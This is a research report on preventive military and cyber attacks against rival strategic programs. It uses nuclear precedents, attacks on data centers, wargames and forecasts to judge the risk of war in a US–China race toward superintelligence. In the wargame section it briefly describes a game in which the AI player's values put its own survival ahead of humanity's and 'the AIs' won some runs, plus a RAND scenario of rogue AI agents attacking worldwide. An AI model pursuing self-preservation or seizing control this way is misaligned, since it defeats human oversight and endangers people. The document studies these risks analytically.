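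| Case | Target's ability to retaliate | What the target did | Effect on the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| US debates about the Soviet Union, 1945–50 | Large army facing Western Europe | Built a bomb by 1949 | None, no attack |
| US plans against China, 1963–64 | Large army, no nuclear weapons | Tested a bomb in 1964 | None, no attack |
| Soviet threats against China, 1969 | Large army, a few nuclear weapons | Prepared for war, then agreed to talks | None, no attack |
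| Israel against Iraq, 1981 | Weak, and at war with Iran | Started a larger secret effort | Disputed |
| Israel against Syria, 2007 | Missiles and chemical weapons | Denied having a reactor and cleared the site | No known restart |
| Stuxnet against Iran, about 2009–10 | Missiles, allied militias, some hackers | Replaced the machines, probably hit back online | Months to two years, disputed |
| Israel and the US against Iran, 2025 | Missiles and drones | Fired on Israel and a US base | Months to two years |
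| Israel and the US against Iran, 2026 | Missiles and drones | Struck targets across the Gulf | Hard to separate from 2025 |

### Attacks that governments considered and rejected

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and some of its officers and officials wanted to use them against the Soviet Union before it caught up. The historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea was widespread but that leaders were often cryptic about it, because it violated an American ideal of never striking first. When Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly called for such a war in August 1950, the government disowned his speech.

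The military case for a preventive attack was also weak. A committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, which could have responded by overrunning much of Western Europe. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb that August, ending a four-year monopoly that the United States had not used force to keep.

China was a more tempting target in the early 1960s because it was weaker and its nuclear program was young. President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would behave recklessly. According to Fuhrmann, his options included tactical nuclear weapons and saboteurs from Taiwan. In July 1963 an American envoy sounded out Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in acting together. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb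 a month later. Officials expected that the drawbacks of a military operation would be too great (a high c in the earlier inequality), and some had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change much (a bearable d).

China had nuclear weapons by 1969. After Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border that March, Soviet officials hinted that they might destroy China's nuclear sites, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react if they did. Moscow wanted to stop the border attacks and probably also to limit a hostile neighbor's arsenal while it was small. China's leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing in October, the month border talks began.

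Some strategists cite this outcome as proof that a bigger nuclear arsenal gives a country leverage. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) rejects this, arguing that weapons built to prevent a catastrophe do not work for extracting concessions. The Soviet threats may have led China to negotiate, but China kept its nuclear program and enlarged it. Nobody outside the Soviet leadership could be sure whether Moscow was bluffing.

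Other governments came closer to attacking. Indian leaders considered destroying Pakistan's enrichment plant on three occasions in the 1980s, and Fuhrmann reports that Indira Gandhi approved a plan and called it off at the last minute. Pakistan considered striking Indian nuclear sites in 1984. In 1994, the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear plants. The defense secretary, William Perry, later said that officials "were prepared to risk a war", but a diplomatic agreement ended the crisis. North Korea's army and artillery threatened South Korea's capital, which was enough to make American officials hesitate without the threat of a nuclear arsenal.

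### Iraq's reactor

On June 7, 1981, Israel destroyed Osirak (also spelled Osiraq), an unfinished French-built reactor near Baghdad, in a raid that lasted less than two minutes. The reactor was under international safeguards, but Saddam Hussein had called its purchase the first step toward an Arab atomic weapon. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin said a few Iraqi bombs would have meant another Holocaust.

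Israel's campaign against Iraq's Osiraq reactor followed several steps of the escalation ladder described in the previous section. Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) describes Israeli deception, a 1979 explosion in France that damaged reactor parts, and the murders of three engineers, in which Israeli agents may have been involved. When these did not stop the project, Israel bombed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The United Nations Security Council condemned the raid with American support, but Israel faced few other consequences. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not retaliate.

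The most disputed question in this literature is whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that as Iraq and an American-led coalition moved toward war in 1990, Israeli specialists were convinced that Iraq would by then have had enough plutonium for nuclear weapons if not for the raid. Reiter disagrees, arguing that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that inspectors and French technicians on site would probably have noticed any attempt, after which France would have cut off the fuel.

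Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could make in a year differed eightfold. A sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms. The CIA estimated 1 kilogram a year, or five years for one bomb. The Iraqis estimated 2 kilograms, French officials 4, and Israel 8, which would be enough for a bomb in less than eight months. A rival's secret algorithm would be even harder to judge than this reactor, which was a known model built by a friendly government.

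After the raid, Saddam released his best nuclear physicist from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. By Reiter's figures, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. It switched from plutonium to enriched uranium and stayed hidden from inspectors. One former inspector estimated that Iraq would have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995 if the 1991 Gulf War had not interrupted the program. Reiter also points out that problems in designing the weapon would probably have kept Iraq from having a bomb by 1991 even without the raid.

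Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources to show that the raid set off a covert weapons program where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Iraq was still on the threshold of having a bomb a decade later. Reiter dates Saddam's order to build a weapon to December 1979, before the raid, but his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist. Several people who knew the program have challenged Hamza's reliability. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, the threat was less advanced than Israel feared, and the raid helped create a worse one.

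Israel's 1981 raid destroyed Iraq's reactor, but Iraq still had its scientists and Saddam still had a motive to seek the bomb. Two months later, the State Department's intelligence branch wrote that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in the bomb, according to The Independent's *1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021). The CIA's assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), called the damage a significant setback that had probably left Iraq's long-range ambitions unchanged.

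### Syria, Stuxnet and Iran

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Israel had first asked George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused because he feared what he called "severe blowback". The Israeli strike caused very little blowback. Syria could have fired missiles at Israeli cities, but it denied that the building was a reactor and bulldozed the ruins. Israel did not admit responsibility until 2018, and its silence let Syria's president avoid a public demand for revenge. Syria is not known to have tried again, though the civil war that broke out four years later would have made that difficult anyway.

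Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it, and think the two countries wanted to slow Iran's nuclear program without a war. For a time, Iranian engineers could not tell sabotage from faulty equipment. Estimates of the delay range from a few months to about two years, and some analysts doubt there was any, because Iran replaced the machines and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks, which many analysts saw as retaliation.

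This is the best precedent for the covert sabotage that MAIM's supporters have in mind, and it supports their hope that a cyberattack need not start a war. It gives less reason to hope that sabotage can resolve a dispute, since the two suspected attackers openly bombed the program 15 years later.

Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear program on June 13, 2025, saying that Iran was close to a nuclear weapon, and the United States joined on June 22 with strikes on three nuclear sites. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people. It responded more carefully to the United States, giving warning before it attacked an American base in Qatar, and nobody died. A cease-fire followed on June 24. An early American intelligence assessment that leaked to the press put the delay to Iran's program at a few months, and the Pentagon later put it at up to two years. International inspectors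 could no longer verify where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was, and Iran stopped cooperating with them.

Eight months later, at the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in a much broader campaign that Washington named Operation Epic Fury. Iran struck back at targets across the Gulf. The stated justification for attacking Iran's nuclear sites remains disputed. Dawn's *What the attack on Iran's nuclear sites means for the non-proliferation regime* notes that Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said inspectors had found no evidence that Iran was running a program to make nuclear weapons.

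*A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* argues that relying more on preventive force would probably raise the risk of escalation between countries. Iran's case fits that argument, since its responses became less restrained from one attack to the next. But a single sequence can't show that the first attack caused the second, because the two governments that attacked Iran had other quarrels with it.

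### When governments attack, and whether it works

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) assembled every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that this was more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target's government was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policies diverged. The coefficient for past violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8. Another team reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same figure, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test the finding on new cases.

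Fuhrmann and Kreps's most worrying finding is that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation kept states from attacking nuclear programs. That seems to contradict the cases above, in which fear of a wider war helped protect China and North Korea. The study's design may explain part of the difference. It counts serious consideration along with actual attacks, so a government that planned an attack and then backed down out of fear can look like one that went ahead. Most of the targets also had no nuclear weapons, so the data offer little evidence of how a government would behave if retaliation could destroy its own cities.

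*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011) studied the effects of 16 attacks on nuclear programs between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's program, but only modestly. Wartime attacks did less, because bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. In November 1943, the Allies dropped hundreds of bombs on a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's nuclear program, which set production back by a few months. In 1991, American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites but left others untouched, some because the United States didn't know they existed.

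They also found that attacks worked best when the attacker struck long before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when an attack is hardest to justify. The problem would be worse with AI. Early on, a rival's project might consist of a few vulnerable buildings, but a government would have little reason to think q was above the threshold for an attack. By the time the danger was clear, the rival might have copied its models and dispersed its computers.

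In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps applied these findings to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. They counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel, and thought an attack on Iran was less likely than news coverage implied because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a direct war with it. That forecast looks poor after Israel's 2025 attack, but the attack is consistent with the theory because Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes in 2024. Fuhrmann and Kreps also warned that Iran had spread its program over many sites and might have hidden some of it. The missing uranium in 2025 bore out that concern.

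### Whether cyberattacks lead to force

*Cyber Strategy* (2018), by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, examines 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014. About 6% produced a concession, and the rivals seldom escalated. *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), by Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov, compares cyberattacks with fighting on the ground in Ukraine and finds little sign that either drove the other. Leaders sometimes use a cyberattack to avoid force. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off an airstrike and reportedly approved a cyberattack instead.

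The same evidence suggests that sabotage works poorly as a warning, because targets seldom give way, just as they seldom escalate. The datasets also miss operations that stayed secret, and they consist mostly of spying and temporary disruption. Even if none of the 192 operations had caused a war, the true risk could still be as high as about 1.5% per operation. At that rate, 50 operations would carry a 53% chance of at least one war.

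In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether Americans judge an attack by its damage or its means, using hypothetical cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks with comparable effects. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when it did as much harm as the other attacks. This suggests a barrier between hacking and bombing, at least in public opinion. But officials would decide whether to retaliate, probably in secret, and the harm they feared would be losing a race to superintelligence rather than damage that voters could see.

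Governments also use cyber access to prepare for a war they expect. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) recounts a US finding from February 2024 that Chinese state-backed hackers had kept access for at least five years to networks that run communications, energy, transport and water. They aimed to disrupt those services in a conflict over Taiwan. Washington issued public warnings and tried to remove the hackers. Restraint was easier because they had not yet done any damage. If a war over Taiwan began and the hackers used that access, the cyberattack would be part of the fighting from the first day.

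### The attack on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that the attack caused structural damage and cut off power, and that fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Amazon warned customers to expect a prolonged recovery because the damage was physical, and advised them to move their work elsewhere. That was easier for customers with copies in another region than it would have been for a company in the middle of a training run that needed most of its chips in one place.

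According to Brookings, Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guard chose the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence operations, but the American Security Project says the stated aim was to find out whether the sites hosted such work. In both accounts, Iran was attacking what it saw as part of an enemy's war effort, and it gave no sign of trying to slow American AI. The section on Taiwan describes this path, in which a commander hits a commercial data center for ordinary military reasons.

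The United States was already bombing Iran, so any military response to the loss of Amazon's buildings can't be distinguished from the rest of the campaign. It is unclear how Washington would have responded in peacetime. The American Security Project notes that no legal framework defines what the government owes to privately owned American AI facilities abroad. Given that uncertainty, an attacker who would never hit a military base might be willing to hit a company's data center. The attacker could also misjudge the American response, because a president might decide after the fact that the data center was a vital national asset.

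The attack also suggests that actors other than major powers could threaten AI infrastructure. Brookings warns that air defenses and reinforced buildings are costly and may not reliably protect against sustained swarms of cheap drones. Sites deep inside the United States or China would be harder to reach, except for saboteurs already nearby.

### Fighting between nuclear-armed states

In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied heights near Kargil. India attacked them with infantry, artillery and aircraft, but its government ordered pilots to stay on the Indian side of the line. More than 500 Indian soldiers died, along with at least several hundred Pakistanis. Pakistan withdrew in July, under pressure from India's advance and from the United States. Advocates of nuclear superiority also cite Kargil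 as evidence for their view, but the Stimson Center disputes this, as it does their use of the 1969 case.

India set itself fewer limits in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India blamed Pakistan and fired missiles at sites on Pakistani territory, including in its most populous province. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, and both sides used many drones. By the fourth day they were attacking each other's air bases, including one near the headquarters of the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. A cease-fire followed the same day. Trump claimed credit for it, while India said the two militaries had arranged it between themselves.

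These cases show that nuclear-armed states do sometimes bomb each other. They also show that such fighting can stop, although an outside power pressed both sides to end it, and no comparable power could do so in a war between the United States and China. India and Pakistan fought over territory and militants, and neither was trying to destroy something that the other expected to decide its future. A country whose AI project had been bombed might find it harder to stop fighting after four days, because it would fall further behind the longer it waited to restart work.

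There have been a few attacks on the strategic assets of nuclear-armed countries. Iraq fired missiles toward Israel's main nuclear site in 1991 but missed by a wide margin, and Israel did not retaliate. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged bombers that Russia could use to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia retaliated with conventional missiles and drones, which it was already firing at Ukraine. Neither Iraq nor Ukraine had nuclear weapons, so Israel and Russia did not have to fear that holding back would expose them to a nuclear first strike.

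### How closely AI resembles these cases

No government has carried out a preventive attack on the strategic program of a nuclear-armed equal. The Soviet Union came closest in 1969, against China, which had a far smaller arsenal. In most cases the attacker, or would-be attacker, already had nuclear weapons and wanted to keep a weaker rival from getting them. This fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. There are few precedents for a lagging China attacking an American project, though in 1967 Egypt planned to destroy Israel's main nuclear site.

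Judging by past cases, an American attack on China also seems more likely than the reverse. The two countries fought each other in Korea, so they meet the condition of past violent conflict, and every country without nuclear weapons whose program was attacked was undemocratic. That pattern may have more to do with the attackers than the targets, since Israel and the United States carried out many of the strikes and few other countries had both the motive and the means.

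Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one nuclear site that mattered, while Iran had at least six by 2012. If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying any single site, it has only a 53% chance of destroying all six. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that the US and China each have hundreds of AI-related targets on their territory, and that neither country could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons. But an attacker might not need to hit them all, because only a handful of sites can train the largest models, and losing those would hurt a project much more than losing a hundred smaller ones.

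Private AI companies are roughly comparable to the foreign firms that supplied reactors. France, which had supplied Iraq's reactor, refused to rebuild it after the raid. Investors and insurers might likewise abandon data centers after one bombing. But AI companies are worth far more to the American economy than any reactor was to Iraq's, and they have the money to rebuild. They also have customers and staff in many countries, so an attack could anger governments outside the race.

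The hardest difference to allow for is that a finished AI model, unlike a reactor, can be copied to another continent within hours, and the copy survives if the original is bombed. An attack would therefore do more to delay the next model than to destroy the last one. Iraq's scientists kept their knowledge after 1981 but needed years to build new equipment. An AI company that lost its main data center could continue at once, though more slowly, on whatever chips it could rent or seize.

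A modest delay might still be worth more in AI. A two-year delay made little difference to the balance between Israel and Iran, because Iran had no bomb at the start or the end of it. In an intelligence explosion, a three-month delay could decide which country was ahead. Leaders who believed this might attack to gain a delay that earlier governments would have thought too short, and might attack again when it ended.

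## Wargames and probability estimates

No government has had to decide whether to attack a nuclear-armed equal over its AI, so researchers study the decision through wargames, in which players act as leaders and respond to one another's moves. Players often do things that no theorist had thought of, but nobody can tell from a game how often real leaders would do the same. Forecasters estimate probabilities, but for a war over AI they rely almost entirely on judgment.

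### Games about an AI race

Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, Shahar Avin of Cambridge and their colleagues created the board game Intelligence Rising. It usually has four teams, which play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A full game takes four to five hours. The designers have tried and failed to make it much shorter, and they find in-person games more instructive than the online version.

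Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025) drew on the experience of the people who ran 43 of these games over four years. Players who had fallen behind in the race often turned to military conflict, which fits the theory that a weakening country may fight before its position gets worse. Players also negotiated international agreements in many games but struggled to make them hold.

This supports the theory only weakly. Facilitators may remember games that ended in war better than games that ended in bargaining. Players also have less to fear from losing than a president does, and some will start a war in a game just to see what happens.

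The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has run its own wargame more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. Each game has 8 to 14 players and lasts about four hours. The scenario begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any person, and China has stolen a copy and is running it. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

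In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which the AI became more capable. A dice roll at the start set the AI's values, and Adler's AI would put its own survival ahead of humanity's. Other people played the American president, the president's chief of staff and the entire AI safety community.

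Every run of this exercise has included cyberattacks. In some runs Taiwan is invaded, and a few have grown into a third world war. Most runs end with somebody building superintelligence. If "a few" means three runs out of 30, the rate of world war is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 27%. That range can't be applied to the real world, because the runs are not a random sample of possible futures. All of them start after a successful theft, with the two countries close together in the race and governments only beginning to consider extreme moves. The AI Futures Project starts there because it thinks any later point would be much harder to predict. The results therefore leave out the chance that the world never reaches that starting point.

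The exercise is also weak confirmation of *AI 2027*, because the group that wrote the scenario had already run more than a dozen of these games before writing it. If both show theft leading to cyberattacks and then to a crisis over Taiwan, they reflect the same group's view and are not independent evidence.

Variants of the exercise are more informative, because they show what changes when leaders think differently. In one variant, the American president fears losing control of AI and leads an international effort to pause it, and the humans easily won a run of this version. In another, China's leaders have this fear and also refuse to accept American dominance, while the Americans behave as most people expect them to. The AIs won a run of that variant. China had little to offer the United States, which was ahead and did not share its fear, and only about nine months before superintelligence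 arrived. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thought China could have played more aggressively.

That run also included conventional missile strikes on data centers, which destroyed much of the world's computing power and made Taiwan more important. If strikes destroy three-quarters of the world's AI chips, a month of Taiwan's production becomes four times as large relative to the remaining supply. Bombing data centers to avoid a war over Taiwan could therefore make that war more likely.

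### What RAND's players did

RAND has run hundreds of simulations about a world with AGI, according to the web page of its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. One game, Breakwater, deals directly with preventive attacks. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 29, 2026) lists the questions behind the game: when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND describes its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so Breakwater does not yet provide a tested answer to any of these questions.

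In another set of RAND exercises, reported in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players' advice to the American government depended on how much time they thought it had, which in turn depended on what they understood "AGI" to mean. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. This matches the theory of preventive attack and also suggests that the leaders most inclined to attack would consult the fewest people.

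In a third scenario, AI agents carry out a worldwide cyberattack. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* reports that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A government that prepares to retaliate against China can't easily ask for China's help in shutting down the same agents. A government that misidentifies the attacker may lose a partner it needs or reassure the country that attacked it.

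Players had similar trouble in seven two-hour games that RAND ran between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* says players, who included former federal officials, could not tell protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart in time to respond. They also worried that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses would be too weak. China's attacks were part of the script, so these games are evidence about how Americans might respond, but not about whether China would attack.

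### War over Taiwan

Games about Taiwan have a longer history and more detailed rules, and they cover the period after fighting begins. In *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran 24 games of a Chinese invasion set in 2026, under rules that left out nuclear weapons. The invasion usually failed, but the United States and Japan lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft within weeks.

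Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham added nuclear weapons in *Confronting Armageddon* (2024), a study by CSIS and a wargaming laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They ran the game 15 times, with the war set in 2028, and some runs ended in a general nuclear exchange. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was about to fail and the players representing China feared that defeat would bring down the Communist Party. Political scientists call such a move gambling for resurrection, in which a leader who expects to lose power anyway takes a huge risk for a small chance of keeping it.

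American diplomacy did more than nuclear threats to prevent this. The American side could get a good result but not total victory, and it had to leave China a way to stop without humiliation. Leaving a way out would be harder in a war that also involved superintelligence. An American president could offer to leave the Chinese government in power after a failed invasion. But if China's leaders thought the United States would have a decisive advantage within a year, they would have little reason to trust the offer and might feel they had lost both the war and the race.

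In a 2022 Taiwan wargame that CNAS ran with NBC's *Meet the Press*, set in 2027, the Chinese team detonated a nuclear weapon near Hawaii to warn the United States away. CSIS later ran 26 games of a Chinese blockade for *Lights Out?* (2025) and concluded that even this more limited use of force creates escalation pressures that are difficult to contain.

Other research makes nuclear use look less likely. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied records of Cold War games played by American officials and officers, and found that the players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Players in a secret government exercise may feel more responsible than players at a think tank, or worry more about their colleagues' opinions. Neither group was Chinese, and the choices of Americans playing Chinese leaders may mostly reflect what Americans believe about China. Nearly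 all the games about AI have the same limitation.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, was the largest of these studies, with 580 players. The researchers gave some teams a cyber weapon that provided secret access to the other side's nuclear command system, and told some that their own system was vulnerable. Fear of being hacked did not lead teams to launch nuclear weapons first, but vulnerable teams were more willing to automate a launch or let junior officers order one. Overconfidence was more dangerous, because teams that trusted their cyber weapon attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. If real leaders behave similarly, a country that believes AI has given it an advantage may be more dangerous in a crisis than one that feels vulnerable.

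### Games played by language models

Some researchers now let language models play the leaders, which makes it practical to repeat a wargame many times. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* reports that Kenneth Payne found models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of his simulations. It also describes a smaller test in which two nuclear-armed states repeatedly found ways out of a border crisis, until the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The designers ran each version only a few times, so the test can't show whether the instructions or some other difference from Payne's setup mattered most.

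Models can also be milder than people. In *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, the human council used diplomacy mostly to set red lines for China, while the AI council sought high-level talks to calm the crisis. After an attack on an American satellite, the AI council also looked into legal remedies.

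These games test models rather than governments, so their results would matter more if leaders relied on such systems for advice in a crisis. The results are also a reason for caution about games with human players, since an instruction to win may produce a war that the same players would otherwise have avoided.

### Delaney's 25%

Delaney has published one of the few numerical estimates that deal directly with superintelligence, on whether MAIM would work as its supporters expect. Delaney breaks this question into three premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

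Delaney's first estimate is a 70% chance that China will expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone builds superintelligence. He defines this as the Communist Party falling or China ceasing to be a great power. The estimate is high because he expects Chinese leaders to learn a great deal as AI improves. He does not go higher because they may find it hard to take speculation about decisive advantages seriously.

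Delaney gives a 60% probability to the second premise, that China will then attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. He thinks China would not trust any American promise of restraint. The United States could instruct its models never to help overthrow a foreign government, but it may not want to limit itself that way. An attack is less likely because China would fear retaliation and because bombing another country's civilian companies is far outside what governments now consider normal. China might also hope to keep up by copying American models.

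The third, which Delaney also puts at 60%, is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and China might agree to limit its own AI in return. A president could present the retreat as a response to America's safety worries. But hawks could call any concession weakness, and the United States might keep working at protected sites or spread the work across many smaller ones.

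Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. This is the probability that sabotage, or the threat of it, slows AI by at least six months. It is not the probability of war. Delaney gives no figure for the case in which the United States refuses to back down, but his numbers imply one:

| What happens | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 0.3 | 30% |
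| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |

The 17% is calculated from Delaney's numbers; he did not forecast it himself. It is not a probability of war, because a government that refuses to back down could rebuild its data centers, retaliate with cyberattacks or impose sanctions. This branch would add about 5 percentage points to the risk of war if 30% of such confrontations became wars, and less than 2 if only 10% did.

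War could also come from the other branches. Delaney's list of possible Chinese attacks includes missile strikes and nuclear weapons, so the United States might back down only after many people had died. China might also attack and fail. Suppose the 60% for the second premise combines an 80% chance that China attacks with a 75% chance that the attack works. Then there is a 14% chance of a Chinese attack that causes less than six months' delay, which would leave the United States with most of what it needed to finish.

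Delaney sets no deadline, so nobody can turn his figures into a yearly risk. He also assumes an American lead.

### When the premises change

People who accept Delaney's structure can still reach very different estimates. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat of sabotage is not credible, which is a reason to assign the second premise a lower probability. But Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish once a war over Taiwan had begun, and that supports a higher one. The table below shows how invented alternative probabilities change the result.

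| Case | China expects disempowerment | China attacks effectively | US backs down | Delay, US backs down | Delay, US does not back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's figures | 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% | 17% |
| Chinese leaders doubt superintelligence | 40% | 60% | 60% | 14% | 10% |
| Sabotage is not credible | 70% | 30% | 60% | 13% | 8% |
| War over Taiwan has begun | 70% | 80% | 40% | 22% | 34% |
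| US commits itself to severe retaliation | 70% | 30% | 20% | 4% | 17% |
| Every premise is ten points likelier | 80% | 70% | 70% | 39% | 17% |

In the Taiwan row, Delaney's 25% changes only slightly, but the chance of a confrontation doubles. In the retaliation row, a public commitment to retaliate halves the chance of an effective attack, but a confrontation is as likely as before because a president who has made that promise will find it harder to back down. Delaney lists such a commitment as a sensible policy for people who would rather America race than submit to sabotage, but they would have to hope that it deterred China even more than this row assumes.

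The premises may also depend on each other. Delaney treats them as largely independent, though he notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard. Multiplying the probabilities of related premises is correct only if each estimate assumes that the earlier premises are true. People who estimate the three separately may forget to do this.

Suppose the American government is equally likely to be yielding, with a 90% chance of backing down, or stubborn, with a 30% chance. The average is still 60%. If China can tell which it faces, it might attack a yielding government 90% of the time and a stubborn one 30% of the time, which also averages 60%. The chance that China attacks effectively and the United States backs down then rises from 25% to about 32%, and the chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses falls from 17% to about 11%.

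Suppose instead that a bitter rivalry makes China more likely to attack and the United States more stubborn. If China attacks a stubborn government 90% of the time and a yielding one 30% of the time, the chance of backing down falls to 19%, and the chance of refusal rises to 23%. Both cases keep Delaney's three averages, but the risk of a confrontation is more than twice as high in the second.

### Forecasts of war in general

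Surveys about war usually cover events that have nothing to do with AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a large tournament for experts and for superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions. In 2024 it surveyed superforecasters and nuclear specialists. In late 2024, the Atlantic Council polled strategists and other foreign policy specialists about the next ten years.

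| Survey | Respondents | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, across all subjects | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median of 8% among nuclear experts, 4% among superforecasters |
| Nuclear risk survey, 2024 | 110 experts and 41 superforecasters | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people by 2045 | Median of 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters |
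| Atlantic Council, late 2024 | 357 | A world war among great powers by 2035 | About 40% expected it |
| Atlantic Council, late 2024 | 357 | China tries to take Taiwan by force by 2035 | About 65% agreed |
| Atlantic Council, late 2024 | 357 | Some country or group uses a nuclear weapon by 2035 | About 48% expected it |

The Atlantic Council's figures look much more alarming, but they are shares of respondents who expect an event, so 40% expecting a war does not mean a 40% chance of war. If every respondent thought the chance was 30%, none would expect a war, and the survey would report 0%. The nuclear survey did ask for probabilities, but it set a very high threshold. Neither a single weapon exploded over the sea as a warning nor a conventional war that killed a million people would count.

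The gap between experts' and superforecasters' estimates is also large. Experts know more about the weapons, but people who study a danger for a living may be inclined to think it likely. Superforecasters have better records, but mostly on questions that were settled within a year or two, so nobody can use those records to check a forecast for 2045 or to decide which group to trust.

All these answers also predate the events of 2026, including the war with Iran and the agreements between Trump and Xi. Forecasts on public platforms such as Metaculus reflect new events sooner because volunteers can revise them at any time, but they still depend on how each question defines its terms. For example, a question about war between the United States and China might require a certain number of deaths, in which case months of sabotage against data centers would not count as war if it killed fewer people.

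### Why these are not forecasts of war over AI

A general forecast of a US-China war combines every possible cause, including an invasion of Taiwan, a collision at sea and a crisis in Korea. It also combines scenarios in which somebody is close to superintelligence with scenarios in which nobody is. A forecaster who thinks superintelligence is far away may therefore give war a low probability and still think a real race would be extremely dangerous.

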